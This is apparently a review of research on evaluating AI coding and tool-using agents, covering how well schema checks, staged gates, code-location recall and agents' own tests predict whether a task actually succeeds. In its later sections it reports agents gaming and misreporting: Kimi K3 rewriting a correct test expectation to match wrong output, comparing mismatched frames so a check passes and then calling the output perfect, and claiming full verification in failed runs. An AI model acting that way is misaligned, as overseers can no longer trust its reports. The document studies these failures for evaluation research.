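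Verification reduced incorrect final claims by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT model received the evidence and could use it, but it already reported outcomes cautiously enough to avoid the false claims the test targeted. The two recovery features had the full 100-point effect for every model, which makes sense because an agent with no means of resuming a call has little chance of recovering it, however capable the model is.

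Wang injected the faults deliberately, so the figures measure how much a feature helps once a fault has occurred, not how often lost replies or false reports occur in practice. An evaluator therefore cannot use them to determine how much an effect gap lowers the predictive value of an accepted call.

### How tool use relates to the final answer

Correlations across many tasks give a broader view of how closely an agent's steps track its results. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TerraBench*, tested models on 403 Earth-science tasks that required tools for weather data, satellite images, maps and simulations. They compared each agent's tool calls with those in a reference solution, and scored its numerical answers separately. An answer received full credit within a set tolerance, and the credit halved for each further tolerance-width of error. The correlations with the answer score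 were:

| Aspect of tool use | What the score measures | Correlation with the answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | Share of reference steps that the agent matched with the same tool or a related one | 0.359 |
| Order | Similarity between the agent's sequence of tool types and the reference sequence | 0.357 |
| Tool category | Overlap between the types of tool used | 0.328 |
| Arguments | Accuracy of the inputs on matched steps | 0.193 |

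All four correlations are positive, so better tool use tended to go with better answers. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, which is about 13% for tool choice and 4% for arguments (own calculations). All four measures compare the agent's steps with a known solution, which a schema check doesn't have, and none is itself a schema or execution check. Even so, each leaves most of the variation in answers unexplained.

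Arguments may still matter despite their low figure. Wrong argument values appeared in 69.5% to 96.8% of failed items, depending on the model. Many tasks took 50 to 60 steps, and one wrong date or region can make the answer wrong while barely changing the average over matched steps. Argument accuracy also leaves out steps the agent never matched. GPT-5.5 had lower argument accuracy than GPT-5.4 (39.7 versus 54.1) but more than twice the answer score (26.5 versus 12.3).

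The correlations also don't show that good tool use makes success likely. An agent that never uses the right tools will rarely get the right number, and enough such runs would produce a positive correlation even if good tool use seldom led to a correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model tested, scored 59.2 out of 100 for tool use overall, but only 22.9% of its answers were within tolerance. Differences between models can also raise a correlation, because a stronger model tends to do better on both measures.

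Several process scores together can predict more than any one alone. Nguyen and colleagues combined the four scores with the share of valid calls to predict whether a run got every part of its answer right. The combination had an AUROC of 0.803, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Intermediate information can thus help rank runs even when most of the runs that look good still fail.

### What stricter checks can close

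These gaps are a reason to write stricter checks, and a strict enough check would in principle predict success well. But a stricter check usually closes only one of the gaps, and some take more work to close than others.

Tighter schemas are the easiest option, but they do little to prevent calls that are valid and still do the wrong thing. A schema can restrict an airport field to real codes, but the agent can still choose the wrong airport. Sigdel and Baral gave a model the same information about its tools as prose, as a formal schema, or as a schema with detailed error messages. The schemas reduced calls with invalid inputs but not semantic misuse. The evidence is weak because the experiment used one very small model, with half a billion parameters, which completed none of the tasks in any condition. The experiment therefore could not show whether fewer invalid calls would help a more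 capable agent succeed.

Detecting a call that is valid but wrong for the task requires information about the task. Lin and colleagues' evaluator can reject a refund for the wrong charge only because someone has specified the required evidence, the correct target and the exact arguments for each case. Writing these specifications is feasible for a benchmark of 656 cases, but much harder for an airline whose customers make new requests every day.

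More tests, or a requirement that tests execute every branch, can narrow the coverage gap. Cheng and colleagues went further by comparing formal models with logs of the real system. Adding Etcd Raft to their benchmark took one researcher four days, and most of the effort in adding a system goes into modifying its code to produce the logs. The comparison also covers only behaviour that occurs in the logged runs. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests may not help, since they can contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

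The software can close the effect gap by reading the database after each change to confirm the result. This requires an extra call and an up-to-date source. In the simulated mailbox that Singh and colleagues used, message lists did not consistently reflect the agent's changes, so an agent checking its work could see the old state. Reading the database also does not close the meaning gap, because it can confirm that a reservation has moved to 14 June but not that it was the right reservation.

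To close all three gaps in the rebooking task, an evaluator would have to specify the correct reservation, flight and refund, test the code on the relevant inputs, and read the final records. Much of this is the work of building an outcome grader, which intermediate checks were supposed to avoid. A compromise that takes less work is to write rules that hold for every task. For example, the airline could reject any call whose reservation code does not belong to the customer in the conversation. This rule would only have to be written once, and it would stop the agent from changing a stranger's booking, but not from changing the wrong booking for the right customer.

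## A chain of gates measured stage by stage

When an agent's work goes through several checks in sequence, an evaluator can count how much fails at each one and how much of the work that passed the first check reaches the end. The benchmark *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes these counts possible by scoring the same tools at four levels, from the format of their definitions to whether another agent can complete tasks with them. Models that could run and repair their code got far more of it past the early levels, but for some models a smaller share of what passed then reached the last level.

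### Building tools from a plain requirement

Tool-Genesis requires the model to invent tools, whereas most benchmarks of tool use supply them. The model receives a plain-language description of what people need and writes a definition for each tool, following the Model Context Protocol. It then writes a server, the program that offers the tools and runs them when an agent calls them. For the airline in the rebooking task, the description might say that an agent must be able to find bookings, change flights and pay refunds. The model would have to decide to create a tool like `change_flight`, work out that the tool needs a reservation code, a flight number and a date, and write the code that makes the change.

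To get reference tools for comparison, the researchers collected public servers in August and September 2025. They removed servers that did not launch, near-duplicates, and servers that needed outside accounts, and reviewers checked the rest by hand. This left 86 servers with 508 tools. An LLM wrote tasks for these servers, and 2,150 tasks survived filtering. A typical task takes six steps and uses three different tools. The benchmark also has 9,441 unit tests, which are hidden from the model under test. The researchers took some of these tests from recorded tool calls and had an LLM write others where coverage was thin.

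A separate agent, built on the mid-sized open model Qwen3-14B, then attempts the tasks with the new tools. This agent stays the same whichever model wrote the tools, so differences in its success come from the tools, not from differences in skill at using them.

### What each level measures

Level 1 has two scores. Compliance is the share of servers whose list of tools is readable and in the required format. The launch rate is the share of attempts in which a server responds within a time limit, with three attempts per server. Under the published formula, compliance is calculated from the list the running server returns, yet some models scored well on compliance when almost none of their servers launched. The compliance scores therefore probably come from the definitions the model wrote, before any server ran.

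Level 2 compares the model's definitions with the reference ones. Software pairs each new tool with the reference tool whose name and parameters are most similar overall, and counts the pair as a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Precision *P* is the share of the model's tools that have a match, and recall *R* is the share of reference tools that have one. The score, called Schema-F1, combines them:

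Schema-F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the airline's reference server had four tools and the model wrote five, three of which matched, *P* would be 0.6, *R* would be 0.75 and Schema-F1 would be about 0.67. The comparison ignores the code, so a sensibly named tool that does nothing when called can still count as a match.

Level 3 runs the unit tests, first with ordinary inputs and then with a stricter set that adds invalid and borderline ones. Xia and colleagues describe the result as the share of tools that pass, but their formula averages partial scores. Half of each score depends on whether the output has the expected field names, and the other half on how closely its text matches the expected text. If `issue_refund` should report a refund of 70 but reports 700, the field name is right and the text differs by one character, so the tool would score highly despite paying ten times the correct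 amount.

At level 4, an LLM judge scores the Qwen3-14B agent's runs from 0 to 1, both with the new tools and with the reference tools. The published formula for combining the two scores is:

task success = (1 − *s*_ref) / (1 − *s*_new + *ε*)

Here *s*_ref is the judge's score with the reference tools, *s*_new is its score with the new ones, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the reference run is perfect, the numerator is zero, so the task counts as a complete failure even if the new tools also worked perfectly. If the reference run scores 0.5 and the new one 0.9, the result is about 5, on what is meant to be a scale of success. The formula is probably a misprint, so the level 4 figures are safer to use for comparing models than as literal success rates. The judge may also pass runs that failed, as Im's LLM judge often did on customer-service tasks.

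### Scores with and without repair

Xia and colleagues tested models in two modes. In single-pass mode, the model wrote the definitions and the server without running anything. In the other mode it had closed-loop repair, which means that it could run its own output, read the errors and revise, for up to ten steps. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Mode | Compliance | Launch | Schema-F1 | Strict unit tests | Task success |
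|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Single pass | 0.686 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| | Repair | 0.767 | 0.694 | 0.646 | 0.121 | 0.332 |
| Qwen3-14B | Single pass | 0.791 | 0.186 | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.128 |
| | Repair | 0.686 | 0.807 | 0.707 | 0.178 | 0.453 |
| Qwen3-235B | Single pass | 0.884 | 0.333 | 0.320 | 0.108 | 0.287 |
| | Repair | 0.686 | 0.971 | 0.722 | 0.212 | 0.472 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Single pass | 0.872 | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.037 | 0.103 |
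| | Repair | 0.849 | 0.977 | 0.912 | 0.255 | 0.581 |
| GPT-5.1 | Single pass | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.688 | 0.161 | 0.372 |
| | Repair | 0.895 | 0.941 | 0.867 | 0.246 | 0.604 |

In single-pass mode, a correct format was very weak evidence that a server would start. Qwen3-8B's compliance score was 0.686, but its launch rate was only 0.012, or one server in 86. The smaller Qwen3-4B scored 0.651 for compliance, and none of its servers launched. With repair, launches became common, and failure to launch was no longer the main obstacle. GPT-5.1 had the highest task success of any model tested, and 94% of its servers launched, but its strict unit-test score was only 0.246. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably score higher at every level.

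The low single-pass Schema-F1 values in the table mostly reflect servers that did not start, rather than a separate hurdle. Schema-F1 never exceeds the launch rate for any model in either mode, and Qwen3-4B, which launched no servers, scored zero at every later level, so servers that fail to launch appear to score zero from then on. If so, dividing Schema-F1 by the launch rate gives the average score of the servers that did launch. For GPT-5.1 this is 0.91 without repair and 0.92 with it (own calculation), so repair made more of its servers start but hardly changed how well their interfaces matched the reference.

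Task success is usually higher than the strict unit-test score, which would be impossible if the levels were scored on the same scale and each one could only pass what had passed the level before. A task typically needs three tools and ordinary inputs, while the strict tests cover all the tools and include invalid inputs. For example, an airline agent can rebook a customer with a `change_flight` tool that would crash on a misspelled date.

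An average over tests also does not show how faults are spread across servers. *MCPGen* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing missing tools for 100 software projects, with no chance to repair them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's tools passed their own tests 63.8% of the time when inserted one by one. When all its tools were inserted together, 41% of projects passed their integration tests. Some drop is inevitable because one faulty tool can break a project. But if faults were scattered at random, with about nine tools per project, fewer than 2% of projects would have had no faulty tool (own calculation). The faults must therefore have clustered in particular projects, or else the integration tests missed many of them.

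Some numbers in Xia and colleagues' discussion contradict their table. They write that Qwen3-32B launched 0.938 of its servers in single-pass mode, but the table gives 0.282. They also write that it beat Qwen3-235B in that mode but lost to it with repair, while the table shows the reverse order in both modes. The table is more reliable, because their separate count of how much work passed level 1 gives about 25% for single-pass Qwen3-32B, close to the table's launch rate.

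### How much work reaches the last level

That count is the cumulative pass-through, the share of all attempts that have passed every level so far. (Xia and colleagues also propose a score called Signal–Validation Alignment, or SVA, for how far high check values coincide with valid downstream runs.) Dividing the pass-through at level 4 by the pass-through at level 1 gives the share of level 1 passers that reach the end, which is the positive predictive value of passing level 1. The columns for this share are own calculations:

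| Qwen3 size | Single pass: level 1 | Single pass: level 4 | Share of passers reaching level 4 | Repair: level 1 | Repair: level 4 | Share of passers reaching level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1.11% | 0.12% | 11% | 65.34% | 8.85% | 14% |
| 14B | 17.52% | 3.99% | 23% | 84.06% | 7.97% | 9% |
| 32B | 24.84% | 5.44% | 22% | 83.02% | 15.69% | 19% |
| 235B | 31.60% | 9.47% | 30% | 91.36% | 30.01% | 33% |

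At every model size, repair increased the share of work that reached level 4, doubling it at 14B and tripling it at 235B. Repair had a less consistent effect on the chance that a server that passed level 1 would reach level 4. At 14B, that chance fell from about 23% without repair to 9% with it, while at 235B it rose only from 30% to 33%.

Even at 235B, however, passing level 1 was much less informative about reaching level 4 when repair was used. Without repair, 9.5% of all attempts reached level 4, and knowing that an attempt had passed level 1 raised its estimated chance by about 20 percentage points. With repair, 30.0% of all attempts reached level 4, and knowing that an attempt had passed level 1 raised the estimate by less than three points, to 32.8%. Because 91% of attempts with repair passed level 1, passing it could not raise the estimate much above the base rate.

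The pass-through figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. Xia and colleagues do not define the score that counts as passing each level. Level 1 cannot require compliance as their table measures it, since Qwen3-235B with repair passed level 1 in 91% of attempts but had a compliance score of 0.686. A level 1 pass seems to mean roughly that the server launched. The sample is also small. If the percentages applied to the 86 servers, the fall at 14B would be from three or four successes out of 15 to seven out of 72, which could easily be chance. There are many more tasks than servers, but tasks on the same server share its faults, so they add less evidence than their number implies.

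The table of scores offers a partial cross-check, again on the assumption that servers that fail to launch score zero later. Dividing the later scores by the launch rate gives these averages for servers that launched (own calculations):

| Model | Strict unit tests, single pass | Strict unit tests, repair | Task success, single pass | Task success, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
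| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

This supports the conclusion that repair lowered the average quality of the 14B model's launched servers. It conflicts with the pass-through figures for the 235B model, because the quality of that model's launched servers now appears to fall too. GPT-5.1's launched servers improved with repair, so repair does not always lower quality.

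### How repair lets weak servers through

A server that cannot start usually produces an error that identifies the problem, such as a missing library or an undefined variable. A model with repair reads the error and fixes that line. But if `change_flight` moves the wrong reservation, the server starts normally and produces no error. The benchmark's unit tests are hidden, so the model will find the mistake only if it tests the tool itself. Repair can therefore remove the fault that stopped a server from launching and leave the others in place. Many of these servers would have failed at level 1 without repair, but now pass it and fail later.

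A rough calculation shows how this could produce the 14B result. Suppose the 17.5% of servers that launched without repair would have kept their 23% success rate with it. They would then account for half of the successes at level 4, and the 66.5% that launched only because of repair would have a success rate of about 6%. For the 235B model, the same calculation gives a success rate of 34% for servers that needed repair to launch, slightly better than the 30% for those that didn't (own calculations). These figures are only illustrative, since repair may also have improved servers that would have launched anyway.

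Repair shifts the point where most attempts fail from level 1 to later levels. Out of every 100 single-pass attempts by the 235B model, 68 failed at level 1 and 22 failed later. With repair, nine failed at level 1 and 61 failed later. Xia and colleagues also conclude that repair mainly removes early structural failures and leaves the deeper tests as the bottleneck.

Experiments on ordinary programming problems support the idea that models fix launch errors more easily than logic errors. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models 164 short Python problems and let them revise failed solutions up to four times. The models fixed about 77% of failures caused by an undefined name and 66% of those caused by invalid syntax, but only 45% of those where the code ran but gave a wrong answer. On a second set of shorter problems, they fixed about 63% of wrong answers, so the size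 of the gap depends on the problems. The models saw the error from each failed test, which is more help with wrong answers than Tool-Genesis provides.

Help with an early gate can also leave the pass rate at the later one unchanged. In *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026) had four models write 113 detectors, small programs that look for a particular fault in Android apps. Each detector had to compile and then pass a set of tests. The models had five attempts and received the error messages from each, but never saw the tests' code. When the researchers also supplied extracts from the programming framework's technical reference, the share of detectors that compiled rose from 85% to 95%. The share of compiled detectors that passed the tests was about 73% either way (own calculations, pooling the models).

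That average hides differences between models. For Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, the reference material raised the share of detectors that compiled from 74% to 92%, while the share of compiled detectors that passed fell from 68% to 62%. This pattern resembles the result for Qwen3-14B in Tool-Genesis. For Kimi K2.7 Code, the share of compiled detectors that passed rose from 64% to 70% (own calculations). With only about 100 detectors per model, neither change is conclusive.

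Feedback from the tests did improve results at the later stage. Across the three settings in which the models received the technical reference, a developer guide or both, 52.7% of 1,261 compiled detectors passed before the models were given any test results, and 73.4% passed afterwards. Whether repair weakens an early check therefore depends partly on the feedback, because a model that receives only launch errors can fix only what prevents a launch, while failed tests also let it work on the logic. However, the same tests guided the repairs and decided the final score, so some of the gain may come from fitting those particular tests.

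Training can also get more work through the early levels. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 examples in which another model had built a working server. Its single-pass launch rate rose from 0.012 to 0.047 and its task success from 0.012 to 0.026, both still very low. With repair, launch rose by 12%, from 0.694 to 0.777, and task success by 19%, from 0.336 to 0.399 (percentages are own calculations), so the extra launches did not lower the average task success of launched servers. Some of the starting values in this experiment differ from those in the main table, so only the changes are worth comparing.

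### Where other chains lose their work

In Tool-Genesis, the first gate is easy once models can repair their code, and most of the losses come later. *TAG* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a pipeline that turns hypotheses about behaviour in computer logs into monitoring rules. At the first gate, an LLM's database query must run on live data and pass at least 14 tests. This gate discarded 52.5% of 931 hypotheses, while each later gate passed between 87% and 99% of those that reached it. Of the hypotheses that passed the first gate, 75% reached the end (own calculation), compared with 36% of all hypotheses.

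An early pass was therefore much more informative in this pipeline than a launch was in Tool-Genesis with repair. This is probably because the pipeline's first gate tests what the query does, whereas level 1 of Tool-Genesis tests little more than whether the server responds. The 331 rules that passed the last gate counted as ready for use, but the figures do not measure how many of them detect the behaviour they are meant to.

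The stage with the most failures can also differ between models. *FDE-Bench* (2026) tests agents on configuring the environment software runs in, with gates for whether the software builds, reaches a stable ready state, behaves correctly and conforms to requirements. Of the runs that built successfully, 110 (12.2%) never became ready. This was the largest group among the 313 failures, but Claude Sonnet 5 failed most often at conformance and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at behaviour. An evaluator who kept only the readiness gate would miss the most common type of failure for both models.

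## Failures after the last passed check

A run can pass every stage check and still fail, either because the agent fails at something no check tests or because it undoes correct work after passing. Suppose evaluators of the rebooking task check that the agent finds the customer's booking, finds the morning flight and moves her onto it. An agent can pass all three checks and then refund the wrong amount. It can also call `change_flight` again while trying to sort out the refund and leave her on a different flight.

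### Editing the right code and still failing

Agents that repair software provide the most detailed evidence. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first released as *TRAJEVAL*) analysed 16,758 trajectories by seven models in three agent designs. SWE-Agent has special tools for viewing and editing files, OpenHands has more general ones, and LiveSWEAgent has only a command line. Many of the trajectories came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 Python projects. The agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) and succeeds if the patched software passes the project's tests.

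Every issue has a reference patch that resolves it. The researchers used this patch to measure how far each agent got:

search recall = reference files the agent opened / all reference files

read recall = reference functions the agent saw / all reference functions

edit recall = reference functions the agent edited / all reference functions

A reference file or function is one that the reference patch changes. The researchers assigned each failed run to the first stage where its recall was below 0.5. If recall was high enough at every stage, the agent had edited the right functions but its patch was still wrong. These are the results for SWE-Agent, with the last four columns as shares of each model's classified failures:

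| Model | Issues solved | Failed at search | Failed at read | Failed at edit | Failed after editing the right functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 41.1% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 25.7% | 9.4% | 27.3% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.0% | 17.7% | 7.2% | 10.4% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 52.6% | 11.7% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 61.2% | 9.1% | 10.7% | 13.4% | 66.8% |
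| GPT-5-mini | 60.4% | 8.6% | 8.0% | 14.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 68.1% |

Few of the stronger models' failures came from not finding the right file. About two thirds came after the models had edited the right functions, when none of the three recall measures could detect a problem.

The weakest model, Qwen3-8B, had 115 of these late failures and the strongest, GPT-5, had 111, while search failures fell from 104 to 11 (own calculations). Late failures made up a larger share of GPT-5's failures mainly because it had far fewer early ones. The comparison is rough, because the researchers could not classify about 180 of Qwen3-8B's other failures.

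The main result for the five stronger models held at recall thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 but changed with the definition of relevant code. When Kim and colleagues also counted code that calls the patched functions or is called by them, the average reference list grew from one file to about 12. Almost all failures then counted as search failures, because agents rarely opened that many of the listed files, even in successful runs.

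The most common point of failure also depends on the benchmark. On PolyBench Verified, which has 382 issues in four programming languages, search accounted for 47.0% of SWE-Agent's classified failures, compared with 19.3% on SWE-bench. The paper's table shows search as the most common failure only for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, although its text says this of every model except GPT-5. GPT-5 failed most often at reading the right functions (41.3%), and only 31.2% of its failures came after it had edited them.

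When GPT-5 received confirmation each time it opened a file that the reference patch changes, the share of SWE-bench issues it solved rose by only 4.6 percentage points. This suggests that finding the right code is not the main difficulty for agents on this benchmark. A working agent has no reference patch, so in a second test GPT-5 received confirmation for any file that at least three of six other models had opened. The share of issues it solved rose from 66.0% to 69.0%, but the evidence for an improvement is weak (p = 0.08). GPT-5 solved 39 issues that it had previously failed, but failed 24 that it had previously solved. Nearly half of the files that the other models agreed on were not in the reference patch, so some confirmations may have misled it.

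### Losing correct work

Kim and colleagues classed 39.7% of the 914 late failures on SWE-bench as coherence collapse, in which the agent reaches the right code but then overwrites its changes or keeps revising them without making progress. This figure overstates how often agents lose correct work. In 266 of these 363 runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but its edits had little in common with the reference patch. In the other 97 runs, or 10.6% of the late failures, the agent made an edit that substantially overlapped with the reference patch and then spoiled it.

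In five of those 97 runs, the agent produced a patch identical to the reference, apart from spacing, and later destroyed it. One issue was that Django, a web framework, tried to enforce a maximum text length even when none had been set. Qwen3-32B made the correct change at step 34. Fourteen steps later, it tried to make the same change again and accidentally deleted a neighbouring line that the program needed. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

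The researchers submitted the five lost patches to the benchmark's grader, and all five passed, so a saved checkpoint would have recovered these runs. But the researchers knew which version to save because they had the reference patch. An agent without it would need tests to identify the correct version, and running them after every relevant edit could mean 10 to 40 times as many test runs. Another 25 runs came close to the reference patch, so checkpoints could probably recover at most 30 of the 914 late failures, or about 3%.

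Agents have more chances to break working code when they must keep extending the same software. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents sequences of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. After each request, the grader ran the hidden tests for all the requests so far. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent broke a previously passing test while working on a later request. Agents repaired some of this damage before the end, but tests run only once, right after the request they covered, would have missed the damage.

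*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that such losses were less common. It asked agents to build 73 software features in stages, averaging 3.6 per feature. Of the runs in which every stage passed the tests of its new behaviour, only 7.3% failed the new-behaviour tests for the complete feature at the end. The shorter sequences probably explain much of the difference, and the figure also excludes damage that the agent later repaired. Testing only the last stage was much less reliable. Of the 273 runs that passed the last stage's tests, 69 (25%) failed the tests of the whole feature, in some cases because an earlier stage had never worked.

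Agents may also lose correct work less often once they have a complete solution. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the first complete solution in each run with the final result. They had trained three of their models on examples of a stronger model checking and repairing solutions. Each of these three turned a correct first solution into a wrong final result in fewer than 2% of runs.

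### Checks that agents write for themselves

Agents often test their own work before they stop. These checks could in principle catch faults that an evaluator's stage checks miss, because the agent can design them for the task. Luo and colleagues measured how reliable they are by running ten models three times each on 89 command-line tasks from TerminalBench2.1. LLM judges marked the point where each run first contained a complete solution and recorded the result of the agent's next check. The researchers then replayed each run up to the marked point and graded the solution with the benchmark's tests.

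The agents checked their complete solutions more than 99% of the time. When a check exposed an error, the solution was wrong in 93% of cases on average. Passes were much less reliable, as these results for five of the models and the average of all ten show:

| Model | First solutions that were correct | Correct when the agent's check passed | Wrong solutions the check exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 30% | 70% |
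| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 42% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 56% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 67% | 58% |
| Average of ten models | 32% | 52% | 61% |

A pass raised the average chance that a solution was correct by 20 percentage points, but nearly half of the solutions that passed were still wrong. The four models with the most accurate first solutions also had checks that exposed the smallest share of their errors. Stronger models may avoid the obvious errors and make only ones that are harder to detect, so this result doesn't necessarily mean they are worse at checking.

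Wang and colleagues found that the result of an agent's last test before finishing a stage predicted even less. Of the stages that ended with a passing test, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Of the stages that ended with a failing test, 45.2% still passed the hidden tests.

The timing of the checks probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Luo and colleagues looked at the first check of a first solution, whereas the agents in Wang and colleagues' study could already have fixed whatever their tests could detect. An agent that revises its work until its tests pass will finish with a pass whether the tests are good or bad. When the last test failed, the agents usually ignored it. In 87.5% of these cases, they attributed the failure to something unrelated or to an older problem, but they rarely tested that explanation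 on the original code.

Inadequate checking takes different forms in different models. *CLI-Universe* (Hua, Yao et al., 2026) used an LLM to assign one main cause to each failed run on Terminal-Bench 2, an earlier version of the same benchmark. Problems with checking, including stopping too early, accounted for 47% to 60% of failures by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Shallow checks caused 36% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures, and missing or wrong checks caused 20%. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 10% and 47%.

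Hua and colleagues conclude that the GPT model tends to skip checks altogether, but their data cannot establish this because they group missing and wrong checks together. In Luo and colleagues' runs, the newer GPT-5.5 checked every complete solution, but those runs also used a different version of the benchmark.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of shallow checks from programs that simulate how solid materials move and deform. GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a cube aligned with the coordinate axes, and the program failed on a distorted shape. GPT-5.6 Luna's test allowed an error larger than the movement the program was supposed to calculate, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. Luna's program passed this test but failed all six of the benchmark's tests.

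### When the check repeats the mistake

Testing more shapes or setting a tighter error tolerance would have exposed those faults. More testing helps much less when the agent has misunderstood the task, because it uses the same understanding to write the solution and to decide what the right answer is.

Suppose the customer wants to leave on the morning of 14 June, but the rebooking agent takes "a morning flight on 14 June" to mean a flight that arrives in Boston that morning. It books an overnight flight that leaves San Francisco on 13 June, then checks that the flight arrives before noon on 14 June. The check passes because it relies on the same interpretation as the booking. It can detect a mistake in carrying out the plan, such as accidentally booking an afternoon arrival, but it could reveal the misreading only if its expected answer came from somewhere else, such as the customer confirming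 the departure time.

Wang and colleagues found 239 stages where the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but its code failed the hidden tests of the new behaviour. They included only first stages and stages that followed a successful one, so earlier failures could not explain these failures. Faulty logic or a misread specification caused 54% of them, and a missed case or incomplete work caused another 24%.

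The agents could have known everything the hidden tests required. In a sample of 60 such stages, the specifications stated the behaviour that the agent got wrong in 34 cases and implied it in 12. In the other 14, it followed from the code the agent started with. An agent can therefore write a test for every requirement and still get the expected result wrong in some of them.

Revising the code and the tests together can make them agree without bringing either closer to what the task requires. *TDD-Agent* (2026) presents a system that writes tests and uses the results to improve its code. Most of the system's failed solutions passed its own tests but failed the project's tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that a test with a wrong expectation can also misdirect a repair.

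Sometimes an agent changes a correct check to fit an incorrect solution. In one of the simulation tasks in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Kimi K3 replaced the correct expected value for the stress in a material with a calculation that matched its wrong output. The revised tests passed, but the program failed three of the benchmark's five checks.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a similar case in which Kimi K3 had to design a games console whose video output matched a hidden reference exactly. The agent built its own model of the console for comparison, and its early repairs greatly reduced the mismatch. It removed the remaining mismatch by comparing frame 40 of the design's output with frame 60 of its model. It checked the design this way for seven more turns, then reported that the output was perfect. The grader found that 123 of the 61,440 pixels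 were wrong. In different agent software, Kimi K3 fixed the remaining defect and passed.

Kimi K3 failed 45 tasks in the setup that produced the faulty console. In 35 of them it finished with a report, and in every report it stated that it had verified all the requirements. Li and colleagues attribute this to the agents having to invent their own criteria because they had no access to the grader's.

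Asking another model to review the work may not provide an independent check. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models judge finished code from the request sequences, and the models' verdicts were right only 53% of the time. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

An undetected mistake can also cause an agent to fail later requests. When agents continued from code with such a mistake, they failed the next request 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when they attempted the same request on the developers' own code.

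### How the bottleneck moves as models improve

A stage check that explains many of a weak model's failures can explain a smaller share of a strong model's. On SWE-bench, low recall at one of the three stages accounted for 55% of Qwen3-8B's classified failures but 32% of GPT-5's (own calculations).

Kim and colleagues' counts also allow a rough estimate of how well such a check predicts success. This estimate assumes that every successful run edited the right functions and that none of the failures the researchers could not classify did. Under these assumptions, learning that a run passed the check raises its estimated chance of success from 13% to 36% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 66% to 75% for GPT-5 (own calculations). Part of this difference arises because far more of GPT-5's runs pass the check.

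Hua and colleagues found a comparable shift in the causes of failure. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters for command-line work, and 44% of its failures were execution problems, such as getting stuck or ignoring instructions. Repeating the same step caused 23% of its failures, compared with 0% to 7% for the four leading models. A check for repeated actions would therefore catch a common problem in the smaller model but few of the other models' failures. These percentages rely on an LLM's choice of a single cause for each run, although many runs probably had several.

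Which model counts as strong depends on the task. GPT-5 rarely failed to find the right code on SWE-bench, but on PolyBench 60% of its failures were at the search or read stage (own calculation), so the same recall checks would account for most of its failures there. Newer models also do better on SWE-bench. GLM-5.2 solved 83% of SWE-bench issues in Luo and colleagues' tests, compared with GPT-5's 66%, although the agent software was different. Evaluators who designed their checks around an older model's failures would need to examine a new model's failures before assuming the checks still cover them.

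## Success after a failed check

The second premise is that a run that fails a check will probably fail the task. This doesn't hold when the agent corrects a problem such as a rejected date, or reaches the goal by a route the check doesn't allow for, such as cancelling and rebooking.

How much a failed check lowers the chance of success depends heavily on the agent. In one experiment, two agents used the same model on the same 200 tasks. One agent never succeeded in runs with an invalid tool call, while the other succeeded in 88% of such runs.

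### Where a run first goes wrong

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment, which measured how far agents get before making an invalid call and how often they succeed anyway. A prefix is the part of a trajectory from the first tool call up to some later one, and it is executable if every call in it runs. A scoring program replays the agent's calls in order and checks that each tool is available, the arguments fit the schema, anything the call refers to exists, and the environment accepts the action. The program stops at the first invalid call, but the agent's own run continues to its end, and the benchmark's grader decides whether it succeeded.

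In one example, an agent has to delete a contact. It gives the deletion tool the contact's phone number instead of the stored identifier. Both are text, so the call fits the schema, but no contact has that identifier and the tool rejects the call without changing anything. The agent then searches for the phone number, finds the identifier and deletes the contact. The main measures treat this run as follows:

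| Measure | Definition | The contact run |
|---|---|---|
| First-error depth | Position of the first invalid call, or one more than the number of calls if all are valid | 1 |
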